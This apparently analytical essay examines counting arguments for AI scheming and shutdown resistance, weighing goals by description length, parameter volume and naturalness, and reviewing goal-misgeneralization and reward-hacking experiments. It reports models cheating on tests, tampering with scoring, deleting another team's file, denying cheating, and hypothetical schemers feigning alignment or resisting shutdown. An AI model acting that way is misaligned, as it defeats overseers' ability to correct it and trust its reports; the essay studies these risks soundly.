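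*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's chords to make the general objection that a kind of goal can look common or rare depending on how we describe the space of goals, just as Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa on some maps. One commenter replied that almost no probability distributions over minds give a large share to those that value human happiness. The post's writer called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". The commenter's claim requires a measure over probability distributions, which leads to the regress that Shackel found when he considered averaging over methods of drawing chords.

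The commenter had a more concrete version, which considered every possible setting of a huge neural network's parameters. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a tiny fraction of those would produce a friendly one. The writer agreed that this was a more reasonable starting point, but gave a parallel from biology. Of all possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the writer accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further our description is from how developers train AIs.

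### Which versions need an even spread over goals?

Suppose that 1,000 schemer goals would earn high reward for every non-schemer goal that would. Suppose also that training is *w* times as likely to produce any given non-schemer goal as any given schemer goal. The probability of a schemer is then

1,000 / (1,000 + *w*).

| Value of *w* | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| 1 (an even spread) | 99.9% |
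| 1,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 25% |
| 999,000 | 0.1% |

The strict argument doesn't need a perfectly even spread, but the spread must be even enough that the weights don't cancel out the difference in numbers. In this example, schemers remain more likely than not as long as *w* is below 1,000. The hazy argument works with a less even spread. In the same example, Carlsmith's 25 per cent is compatible with training favouring each non-schemer goal by a factor of 3,000, while Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent requires a factor of nearly a million.

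A larger number of schemer goals doesn't necessarily make either argument stronger, because *w* could be larger too. In the addition example, functions that fail on most new problems outnumber the others by about 10^(185,000,000) to one, yet training found one that generalised. SGD must therefore have favoured functions that generalise by an even larger factor, which nobody would have guessed from the size of the training set. We don't know whether SGD favours non-schemers in the same way, but the number of goals a schemer could have doesn't rule it out.

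Hubinger's version spreads probability evenly over programs or parameter settings instead of goals, so it depends on how much of the network has to be set correctly to produce a schemer. Byrnes's example spreads probability evenly over strings of letters, which amounts to spreading it evenly over goals if every string names a different one.

Many different goals could lead an AI to perform well in training. If we use this claim only to show that good performance doesn't reveal an AI's goal, we don't have to assume that these goals are equally likely. We only need training to have a real chance of producing more than one of them. To conclude that the AI's goal is probably bad, we also have to say how likely the bad goals are.

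## Is there a privileged way to describe and weigh possible goals?

To say how likely the bad goals are, we could look for a privileged description of goals, one we have good reason to use when assigning probabilities. There are at least four candidates. We could give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, to goals that more settings of a neural network's parameters would produce, or to goals that involve natural rather than contrived properties. We could also spread probability evenly over whatever explains an AI's behaviour.

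### Description length

We can apply the principle of indifference to the symbols that describe a goal instead of to the goal itself. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate this with a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. Suppose the first digit of a code is 0 for a vegetable and 1 for a fruit, and a second digit distinguishes apples (10) from oranges (11). If every digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the carrot has probability 1/2, and the apple and the orange have 1/4 each.

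A description ℓ binary digits (bits) long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If a goal has several descriptions, we add up their weights. The total across all goals can't exceed 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another. This lets us give some weight to every goal on an infinite list, which equal weights can't do.

The weights still depend on the code. If the apple, the orange and the carrot each have their own letter, each gets a weight of 1/3. Ray Solomonoff, who in 1960 proposed weighing hypotheses by length, used a universal language, in which we can write any program a computer could run. A goal's descriptions are then the programs that compute its utility function, and the length of the shortest one is the goal's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*.

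Universal languages may seem privileged because they agree about lengths to within a constant. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal languages U and V there is a number *c* such that

|*K*_U(*g*) − *K*_V(*g*)| ≤ *c* for every goal *g*.

We can run any V program in U by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the same interpreter works for every goal. The constant *c* is the length of the longer of two interpreters, one for running V programs in U and one for running U programs in V.

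However, a modest difference in length makes an enormous difference in weight. Suppose that switching from U to V makes one goal's description 100 bits longer and leaves another's unchanged.

| Language | Length of goal A | Length of goal B | Weight of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 200 bits | 250 bits | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ |
| V | 300 bits | 250 bits | 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵ |

The relative weight has changed by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A 100-bit difference between two programming languages is not large, since thirteen characters of ordinary text take up more than 100 bits. If B's description also became 100 bits shorter, which the theorem allows when *c* is 100, the factor would be about 10⁶⁰.

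For any goal we like, we can even build a universal language that gives it most of the weight. To favour the goal of being switched off, for example, we can take an existing universal language, put a 1 in front of every program, and let 0 by itself stand for that goal. The new language can still express everything the old one could, and each old program is only one bit longer. But the goal of being switched off now has more than half of the total weight, so in this sense "most goals" favour accepting shutdown.

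This language is obviously contrived. But to rule it out for that reason, we would need a way to measure how contrived a language is, and that measure would have to be defined in some language too.

The choice of language matters less in Solomonoff's problem of predicting the next items in a sequence, because evidence keeps arriving. If each new item is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under another, 100 items cancel a 100-bit difference in description length. But a schemer and a helpful AI can give the same answers throughout training, and then those answers don't cancel any of the difference between their goals.

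Weighting goals by description length also removes the symmetry that the power-seeking theorems need. Turner and colleagues gave equal weight to every way of swapping a goal's utilities between states. Suppose there are 100 states, each with a different number of paperclips, and the original goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. There are 100!, or about 2⁵²⁵, ways to arrange the utilities. If it takes 20 bits to write "rearrange the utilities as follows" and 525 bits to specify the arrangement, each rearranged goal has only 2⁻⁵⁴⁵ times the weight of the original. Together they have about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, of its weight. Whether most of the weight favours seeking power then depends on a few very simple goals, and which goals are simple depends on the language used to describe them.

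In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the same objection to the idea that neural networks generalise well because they prefer simple models. For any code that gives a hypothesis a short description, there is another that gives it a long one. Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem. The curves *y* = sin(α*x*) have only one parameter, α, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which you can produce any pattern of positive and negative values by choosing α.

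They also ask why we should expect simple models to be right. Classical learning theory justifies a preference for simplicity in the whole set of models that an algorithm can choose from. If that set is limited enough, a theorem guarantees that performance on the training data is probably a good guide to performance on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about individual models, and they think the word "simplicity" makes this gap easy to miss. Similarly, giving a goal more weight because its description is short already assumes something about which goals are likely.

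In their post for AI Optimists, Belrose and Pope point out that if we choose the language so that likely goals have short descriptions, "simple" just means "likely", so we can't use simplicity to find out which goals are likely.

### The volume of network parameters

If an AI is a neural network, it may seem less arbitrary to use the network's parameters as the description language. Developers usually set these parameters at random before training, so we can weigh a behaviour by the probability that a random network would show it. This probability is the volume of parameter settings that produce the behaviour, measured under the distribution the developers used.

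This measure is very uneven. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied small networks that take seven binary inputs and answer 0 or 1. Such networks have 128 possible inputs, which allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They generated 100 million random networks and measured each function's complexity by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

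A random network may still be more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one, because there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. In networks with fairly small initial parameters, the bias towards simple functions cancelled this growth, so every level of complexity was about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues then made the typical initial parameter eight times as large. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so few of them that random networks nearly always computed complex functions.

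The difference also affected what the networks learned. After training on half of the 128 inputs, the networks with larger initial parameters did much worse on the other half when the correct function was simple. Goals could follow either pattern. Even if each simple goal were vastly more likely than each complex one, complex goals could together still have most of the weight, depending on how developers chose the initial parameters.

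The measure also depends on how the network is built. Each unit in a network passes its input through an activation function. In the experiments above, the size of the initial parameters mattered when this was tanh, an S-shaped curve, but hardly at all when it was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to search for better activation functions for more than 20 datasets. For classifying images, it found activation functions close to those already in use. For tables of data and for predicting numerical values, it found ones that made the networks favour more complex functions and improved their accuracy.

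Networks sometimes learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the one the developers intended. Teney and colleagues found that different activation functions could steer a network towards different features of the same images. This is especially relevant to goals because it suggests that when two rules fit the training data equally well, which one gets more weight can depend on a detail of the network's design.

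Parameter volume also has a version of the earlier problem with cubes that can be arbitrarily small. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that for some trained networks, the surrounding region of parameters that give the same behaviour has infinite volume. If a pixel is always blank, for example, the parameters attached to it can take any value without changing the network's answers. They therefore mostly weighted volume by a bell curve, taken from the distribution used to set the initial parameters. They estimated that a random network has a 1 in 10^(360,000,000) chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model.

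The negative logarithm of this probability can serve as a description length, here about 1.2 billion bits, with the network in effect acting as the description language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly relates how small a network's parameters can be to the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. Such results explain why volume and description length often favour similar functions. But they don't show that either is privileged, since the description language depends on the choice of architecture.

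Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to generalise badly. By the end of training, the bad network occupied less volume. This fits the volume hypothesis, which says that networks generalise well mainly because good solutions take up more of the parameter space than bad ones. They caution that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

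Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis more directly. They used networks in which every parameter has one of two values, so that the volume of a behaviour is just the number of settings that produce it. Their smallest network had 75,958 parameters, which is far too many for anyone to check all the settings. They estimated the numbers with a random walk that moves from setting to setting and avoids levels of accuracy it has already visited often. This showed how accurate a typical network would be on new images if we picked it at random from those that fit the training data perfectly. For that network and a set of handwritten digits, the results were:

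| Training images | Typical random network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so volume explains much of the accuracy. But training found better networks than random sampling in every case. The gap usually shrank as the data grew, though for one of the three architectures it widened again between 300 and 600 digits. These networks are tiny, and Pakman and colleagues don't claim to model large ones. Still, the results count against inferring a behaviour's probability from its volume alone, especially when data are scarce. Developers may have few examples that distinguish a helpful AI from a schemer, even if they have trillions of words of text.

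We don't know what parameter volume implies about most goals. These experiments measured functions, which specify an answer to every input. An AI that wants paperclips could pursue them in many different ways, so its goal corresponds to many functions, and we would have to decide which ones count as pursuing paperclips. Nobody has measured the volume of parameters that would make an AI want to seize power.

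### Goals or behaviour?

Huemer's rule spreads probability evenly over whatever explains the rest, so it would favour counting goals if an AI's goals explain its behaviour. Belrose and Pope call the view that they do "goal realism". As they describe it, an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. We could then spread probability evenly over the possible contents of the slot. The parody about overfitting would no longer work, because it spreads probability over behaviour.

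Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many rules of thumb, each of which applies in certain situations, and people may find it useful to summarise the resulting behaviour by saying that the AI wants something.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, show that choosing behaviour at random gives different results from choosing rewards at random and then working out the best behaviour for those rewards. They used toy environments with ten states and four actions in each state, which allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, fixed ways of behaving. A simple program learned to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart, and its most useful clue was how often the agent stayed where it was. Agents with random rewards tended to stay put less and to visit states with more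 exits.

So an even spread over goals favours keeping options open more than an even spread over behaviour does. We saw a similar difference with the panel of coloured buttons, where switching off was much rarer when we counted goals about the screen than when we counted sequences of presses. Goals can also be chosen at random in more than one way. Xu and Rivera's third method rewards only some of the states or moves and produces yet another distribution of behaviour.

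One of Belrose and Pope's arguments against goal realism is that goal slots are inefficient. An engine that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present goal, so they expect training to favour something more specialised. This is a reason to doubt that training will produce a perfectly general engine, but not to doubt that it will produce separate parts. Evolution also shaped whole organisms at once, and they have separate organs such as hearts and lungs. AI assistants already accept a new task in every conversation, which requires some separation between the task and the means of doing it. However, being able to take on many tasks is not the same as having a slot for a *final* goal.

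Belrose and Pope also argue that even a goal written explicitly into an AI may not describe what the AI does. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considers more plans, it will find ones that fool the rating program, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. It won't start blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery.

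This shows that we can't predict behaviour from a label on one component. It is a less convincing reason to think that goals are never basic. The rating program and the language model that proposed the cleaning plan both still help to explain why the system chose it. A different kind of search might also find plans that the language model would never suggest. The hospital would be unhappy with this system even though it isn't scheming.

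The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection couldn't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, since in the frog's environment the dots are usually flies. Belrose and Pope think Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has an exact inner goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and they think the same is true of training an AI. But we can ask what the frog would do with a black pellet without deciding what it really wants. Similarly, people who worry about scheming are asking what an AI would do in situations that didn't come up in training. Reductionism leaves many possible patterns of behaviour in those situations, and we still need a way to weigh them.

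Belrose and Pope suggest looking at the patterns in the training data, since AIs learn to imitate them. This gives reductionism an advantage, because we can study behaviour in data but can't observe a goal slot that may not exist. But they acknowledge that the data may contain conflicting patterns and that it is an open question which ones will prevail in new situations.

Belrose and Pope's most general argument is that an agent's goal can't change without a change in how it would behave in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. But this kind of dependence doesn't show which one explains the other. Perhaps any two different viruses would cause different symptoms in some possible patient, but the virus still explains the symptoms. Belrose and Pope concede that the argument isn't conclusive, since a reductionist could identify goals with brain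 states instead of behaviour.

On either view, Huemer's rule applies at a more basic level than goals or behaviour. Huemer tells us to apply the principle of indifference at the most basic explanatory level we know of, and an AI's parameters explain both its behaviour and its goals, even if it has a goal slot. The initial parameters and the training data in turn explain the final parameters. At that level we may not need the principle, because developers choose the data and know the distribution from which they drew the initial parameters.

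### Natural properties

Philosophers have also looked for privileged descriptions to explain which patterns we should expect to continue. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect emeralds to keep being green, we will predict that those first examined after the date are green, but if we expect them to keep being grue, we will predict that they are blue.

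"Grue" seems contrived because we have to mention a date to define it in terms of "green" and "blue". If we had instead grown up with "grue" and "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, we would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise". Words from each language look complicated when defined in the other, just as which of two goals is simpler can depend on the universal language used to describe them.

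Goodman answered that we should prefer words that are well entrenched, meaning that people have often used them, or words for the same things, to make predictions. David Lewis instead held, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), that some properties are natural whatever language we speak, because things that share them really resemble each other. The perfectly natural ones are the basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more easily we can define them in terms of these.

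If Lewis is right, there is a privileged language for measuring description length, one whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties. But it wouldn't settle much about goals. Definitions of "paperclip" and "helpful" in terms of particles would both be enormously long. The language would favour goals such as gathering as much electric charge as possible in one place, which nobody expects an AI to have. We would also have to decide how many bits each basic word takes, and a difference of 100 bits could again reverse the result.

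Lewis applied naturalness to desires as well. An agent's behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. For example, someone who seems to want a long life might instead want a long life only if they weren't born on a Monday, and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were. Lewis thought that a correct interpretation favours natural contents where it can, so we should take this person to want a long life whatever day they were born.

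Lewis's principle would exclude most of the goals in Gallow's model, which assigns an independent utility to every world. We shouldn't attribute a random goal to an agent if a more natural one explains its behaviour equally well. However, the principle is for interpreting an agent whose behaviour we know, so we can't use it to work out how likely an AI is to behave in a particular way. If an AI would change its behaviour on a certain date, an interpretation that ignores the date is wrong.

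Naturalness also doesn't count against schemers in particular. A schemer can want paperclips all along, so it doesn't need the goal "be helpful during training, then make paperclips", which looks like a grue goal.

The best reason for preferring natural properties in prediction doesn't apply to goals either. W. V. Quine suggested in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that natural selection gave us categories that work, because creatures that kept making bad predictions tended to die. An AI that expected new emeralds to be blue would likewise find out that it was wrong. But an AI that *wants* emeralds to be grue needn't make any false predictions, which is another case of the orthogonality thesis. It could use natural categories to understand the world, and then use that understanding to paint new emeralds blue.

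Entrenchment might carry over in a different way. An AI that learns from human writing will acquire concepts that people often use, and training may more easily produce goals built from those concepts than from others. If so, goals that people can easily describe deserve more weight. But this reason depends on how the AI learned, so it would not apply to an AI that had learned from something else.

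### One pair of goals

We can compare the four candidates using a pair of goals. One AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible for ever (the open-ended goal). Another wants to make paperclips until the end of 2040 and then be switched off (the dated goal). Suppose both make paperclips throughout training, which ends well before that date. If operators try to switch them off in 2041, the open-ended goal favours resisting and the dated goal favours complying.

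| Candidate | Weight of the open-ended goal relative to the dated one | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | About 10¹² if the date and the extra instruction take 40 bits | A language with a short word for the dated goal |
| Parameter volume | Probably above 1, but nobody has measured it | The activation function and the size of the initial parameters |
| Explanatory priority, with a goal slot | 1 if we spread probability evenly over the slot's contents | First dividing goals into those with a date and those without |
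| Natural properties | Higher on Lewis's view, but he gives no number | Using entrenchment, since people often make plans with an end date |

Description length, volume and Lewis's version of naturalness all favour the open-ended goal if we make the usual choices. But in a language like Goodman's, description length favours the dated goal. Let "clipoff" mean making paperclips until the end of 2040 and being off afterwards, and let "offclip" mean being off until the end of 2040 and making paperclips afterwards. The dated goal is now just "clipoff", while the open-ended goal is "clipoff until the end of 2040, then offclip". If the longer description again takes 40 extra bits, the dated goal has about 10¹² times the weight of the open-ended one.

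If the network receives no information about the date, its behaviour can't depend on the date, so volume can't favour either goal. If it does receive this information, a bias towards simple functions should favour ignoring it, though the bias may be weak, as it was in the tanh networks with large initial parameters.

Suppose the AI could have an open-ended goal or any of 10,000 dated goals, each with a different date. If we spread probability evenly over all these goals, the open-ended goal is as likely as any particular dated one, but the AI is 10,000 times as likely to have some dated goal as to have the open-ended one. If we first give "no date" and "some date" a probability of 1/2 each, then divide the second half evenly among the dates, the two classes are equally likely, but the open-ended goal is 10,000 times as likely as any particular dated one. If we instead spread probability evenly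 over "resist" and "comply" in 2041, each gets 1/2, however many dates there are.

In most ordinary languages, "be switched off" would have more weight than either of the two goals because its description is shorter, so we also can't conclude that simplicity favours resisting shutdown in general.

None of these weights depends on what the developers trained the AI to do. If they rewarded it for shutting down on request, or trained it on thousands of tasks with deadlines, goals with an end date could become much more likely, even if their descriptions are longer.

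## Can the training process supply the distribution over goals?

If somebody draws chords by joining two random points on a circle, a third of the chords will be longer than the triangle's side. We can work this out without the principle of indifference because we know how the person draws them. An AI's goals also come from a process. Developers give a network random initial parameters and then train it, usually on examples in a random order. If they repeated this many times with new random numbers, some share of the resulting AIs would resist being switched off. Perhaps this share is the probability we want, and we can stop asking how common such goals are among all possible goals.

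A probability of this kind doesn't depend on how we describe the possibilities. If we know how van Fraassen's factory makes its cubes, we get the same share of small cubes whether we measure their sides or their volumes. Likewise, if 30 out of 1,000 training runs produce an AI that resists shutdown in some test, the share is 3 per cent whether we count shutdown as one outcome or nine.

### Which training runs?

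The probability that an AI will resist depends on which training procedure we imagine repeating. Suppose one developer's methods would produce an AI that resists in 1 per cent of training runs, and another's would in 60 per cent. If we know who built the AI, we know which figure to use. But to forecast what "an advanced AI" will do, we also need to know how likely each method is to be used. If we assign each a probability of 1/2, we get 30.5 per cent. That assignment applies the principle of indifference to methods, which leads to the regress that Shackel found in Bertrand's chord problem.

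This is still progress, because we can find out which methods and data developers use. However, the AIs that people worry about most don't exist yet, and their developers may use methods that nobody has thought of yet. Testing is also difficult, because an AI might resist shutdown only when it has a real chance of succeeding, and developers can't safely create that situation 1,000 times.

### Values that could easily have been different

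We can ask without running tests whether training is likely to produce the permuted goals that the power-seeking theorems count. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have had them instead.

Suppose an AI wants to be shut down. Thorstad thinks the most natural reading of the theorems is that we were lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given the AI one of the many permuted goals that favour staying on. He doubts this, and returns to the example of robbing an old lady instead of helping her across the street. Some people may have grown up to prefer robbery, but Thorstad thinks more than luck explains why others did not.

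Suppose an upbringing gives people the usual values 99 per cent of the time and spreads the other 1 per cent evenly over the remaining permutations. If the only options are helping and robbing, half of the permutations favour a crime, and the probability that someone prefers a crime is 1 per cent. Adding blackmail and murder raises the share of permutations that favour a crime to three quarters, but lowers the probability slightly, to about 0.8 per cent.

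Thorstad argues that an advanced AI would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This is less convincing, because an AI could understand that people would prefer it to shut down without caring what they prefer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused on moral grounds, but an AI that only wanted to give the answers its developers reward would have refused too. The objection is a good reason not to weight all permutations equally, but it doesn't show what weights training would give them.

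### A hundred halvings

Training can produce a rare kind of goal even when other kinds vastly outnumber it. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each update to the network's parameters rules out at least half of the remaining goals, 100 updates could cancel that difference. Similarly, engineers can build a working car even though almost all arrangements of its parts wouldn't work.

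The halvings help only if they remove more schemer goals than non-schemer goals:

(odds of a schemer after training) = (odds before) × (share of schemer goals that survive) / (share of non-schemer goals that survive).

Odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of schemers become even if training removes all but one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the schemer goals and none of the others. If schemers and non-schemers get exactly the same reward, training keeps the same share of each, and the odds stay at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 however long training lasts.

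So it matters whether schemers do even slightly worse. Carlsmith guesses that a schemer's extra planning is a bigger disadvantage than its simpler goal is an advantage, and he supports this with a toy calculation. A schemer might use 0.1 per cent of the successive steps of computation available to a network for each input to work out that it should behave well, while a non-schemer's more complicated goal would take up at most a millionth of the network's parameters. If this is roughly right, training could favour non-schemers, though it might not if developers leave the AI with plenty of computation to spare.

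### The coin at the end of the level

When training examples don't distinguish between two goals, an AI can learn the unintended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI that learned to go right instead of collecting a coin in the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the end of the level, so going right also led to the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the AI still avoided enemies and obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin.

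More levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because going right and going to the coin have the same result in all of them. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference, and doing so in a larger share helped further.

We can roughly estimate how many halvings these levels provide. An AI that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a way to prevent this failure, a baseline agent got randomly placed coins in 55.5 per cent of levels. At that rate, the chance of getting the coin by accident in 118 levels in a row is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. So 118 levels with random coins could provide all the halvings in Carlsmith's example, while a million levels with the coin at the end would provide none. (Training doesn't literally cross goals off a list, so this is only a guide to how informative the levels are.)

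Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. The AI learned to collect coins anywhere, although it had never seen one further left during training. Many other rules would have fitted the training levels, such as collecting coins in the rightmost fifth and otherwise running to the end, but training favoured the simpler and more useful one.

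Langosco and colleagues found other preferences that an even spread over goals wouldn't predict. They trained an AI to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit the training equally well, but the AI went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another maze, they rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys later became plentiful, the AI routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. So an AI may pursue a means because it was useful in training, even where it no longer serves the rewarded goal.

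### Working out the goal from the behaviour

These experiments measure an AI's behaviour, from which we still have to infer its goals. The *CoinRun* agent might have been heading for the wall instead of going right, although further experiments by Langosco and colleagues supported "go right". A success rate alone can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained in the usual way got 59.1 per cent of the randomly placed coins, only slightly more than the baseline of 55.5 per cent. The difference may reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any interest in the coins.

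In their formal account, Langosco and colleagues infer a goal from behaviour with the rule

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the probability we gave the goal before we saw the behaviour. If two goals make the behaviour equally likely, their relative probabilities don't change, and we are back to choosing a distribution over goals. We can often design an experiment that separates the two, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall. But other pairs will remain, including goals that differ only in situations we can't test.

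### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the power-seeking theorems to trained agents. They call a goal training-compatible if, according to that goal, the agent made the best choice in every state it visited during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are compatible with the original CoinRun training.

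Suppose the agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or move on to other new states. Some of these are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. As in the earlier theorems, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a recurrent state turns a goal that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on, as long as the agent gives enough weight to the future. Krakovna and Kramar argue that the new goal is also training-compatible, since the swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent did not visit in training.

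With *n* recurrent states of this kind, and ignoring ties, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is 3/4 with three such states and 99 per cent with 99.

To turn this into a forecast, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is "uniformly drawn from the training-compatible goal set". They therefore narrow down the goals and then apply the principle of indifference to those that remain. They say that the uniformity assumption is a simplification, and ask others to investigate how likely it is to hold. Clark comments that their result replaces one idealisation, that agents are optimal, with another about which goals are compatible with training.

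The result also assumes that the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. We therefore learn nothing from training about the rewards that matter for the choice, and the agent might as well be untrained. The result also counts shutdown as a single state, and would change if we divided shutdown into several states with separate rewards.

The swaps face another problem if the agent could have reached the new states during training but never did. Suppose it could have entered a certain room but always walked past. A goal that gives this room an enormous reward doesn't fit the agent's behaviour, so we can't freely move rewards there. The states an agent avoids in training can therefore tell us something about its goals.

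CoinRun, which Krakovna and Kramar use as their example, is evidence against the idea that training draws evenly from the goals compatible with it. A goal that fits the original training could reward anything in levels where the coin is somewhere else, such as standing on a particular platform. Almost all compatible goals are arbitrary in this way. Yet Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently moved to the right, including across training runs that used different random numbers. Training favoured a goal that extended a simple but wrong pattern to new levels.

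### What language models learn from cheating

Thorstad thinks an AI trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely than a CoinRun agent to learn the wrong goal. When asked about the keys and chests, GPT-4o explained why collecting only keys would be a mistake. But more recent experiments show that language models can also generalise in surprising ways.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. They taught a language model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its own models. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, reason about malicious goals and pretend to share its developers' aims.

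According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, safety training based on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks by itself. Telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable worked much better and almost eliminated the more blatant forms of wider misbehaviour.

This supports Thorstad's view that we need to know how an AI learns before we can say what it will want, but it counts against Thorstad's optimism about language models. Specifying which training runs to include also becomes harder, because two runs could reward the same cheating and produce very different AIs if their instructions differ. Nobody could have predicted this by counting the goals that fit the rewards.

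A cheating model might have any of several goals. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that considers what its grader rewards and behaves accordingly. Such a model's final goal may be the grader's approval, or the model may seek approval to protect some other goal from modification. Only the second kind could be a schemer, but both would try to please the grader.

### Cheating rates

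In recent tests, how often models cheated depended heavily on the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32 per cent among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

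Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33 per cent to 8.5 per cent overall, but four models cheated more under it. Asking models whether they cheated may not reveal it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

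In December 2026 the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave. One of its tests measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

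Each figure describes repeated runs of one finished model, so it doesn't measure the share of possible goals that favour cheating, or even the share of training runs that produce a cheater. The 20 models also aren't a random sample of possible AIs, since a few companies built them on purpose, often by similar methods. The wide range suggests that developers' choices make a large difference, which is a reason not to treat all AIs as draws from a single distribution.

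Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so it also depends on how Gray Swan divides up the situations. A model that always cheats in five scenarios and never in the other 20 has a rate of 20 per cent. If Gray Swan split each of those five into five similar scenarios, the same model's rate would rise to 25 out of 45, or about 56 per cent. The average is still useful for comparing models on the same test, but it isn't the probability that a model will cheat in an untested situation.

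We also can't infer a model's long-term goals from how often it cheats. A model that cheats often may only be trying to finish the task in front of it, while a schemer that suspects it is being tested has a reason not to cheat.

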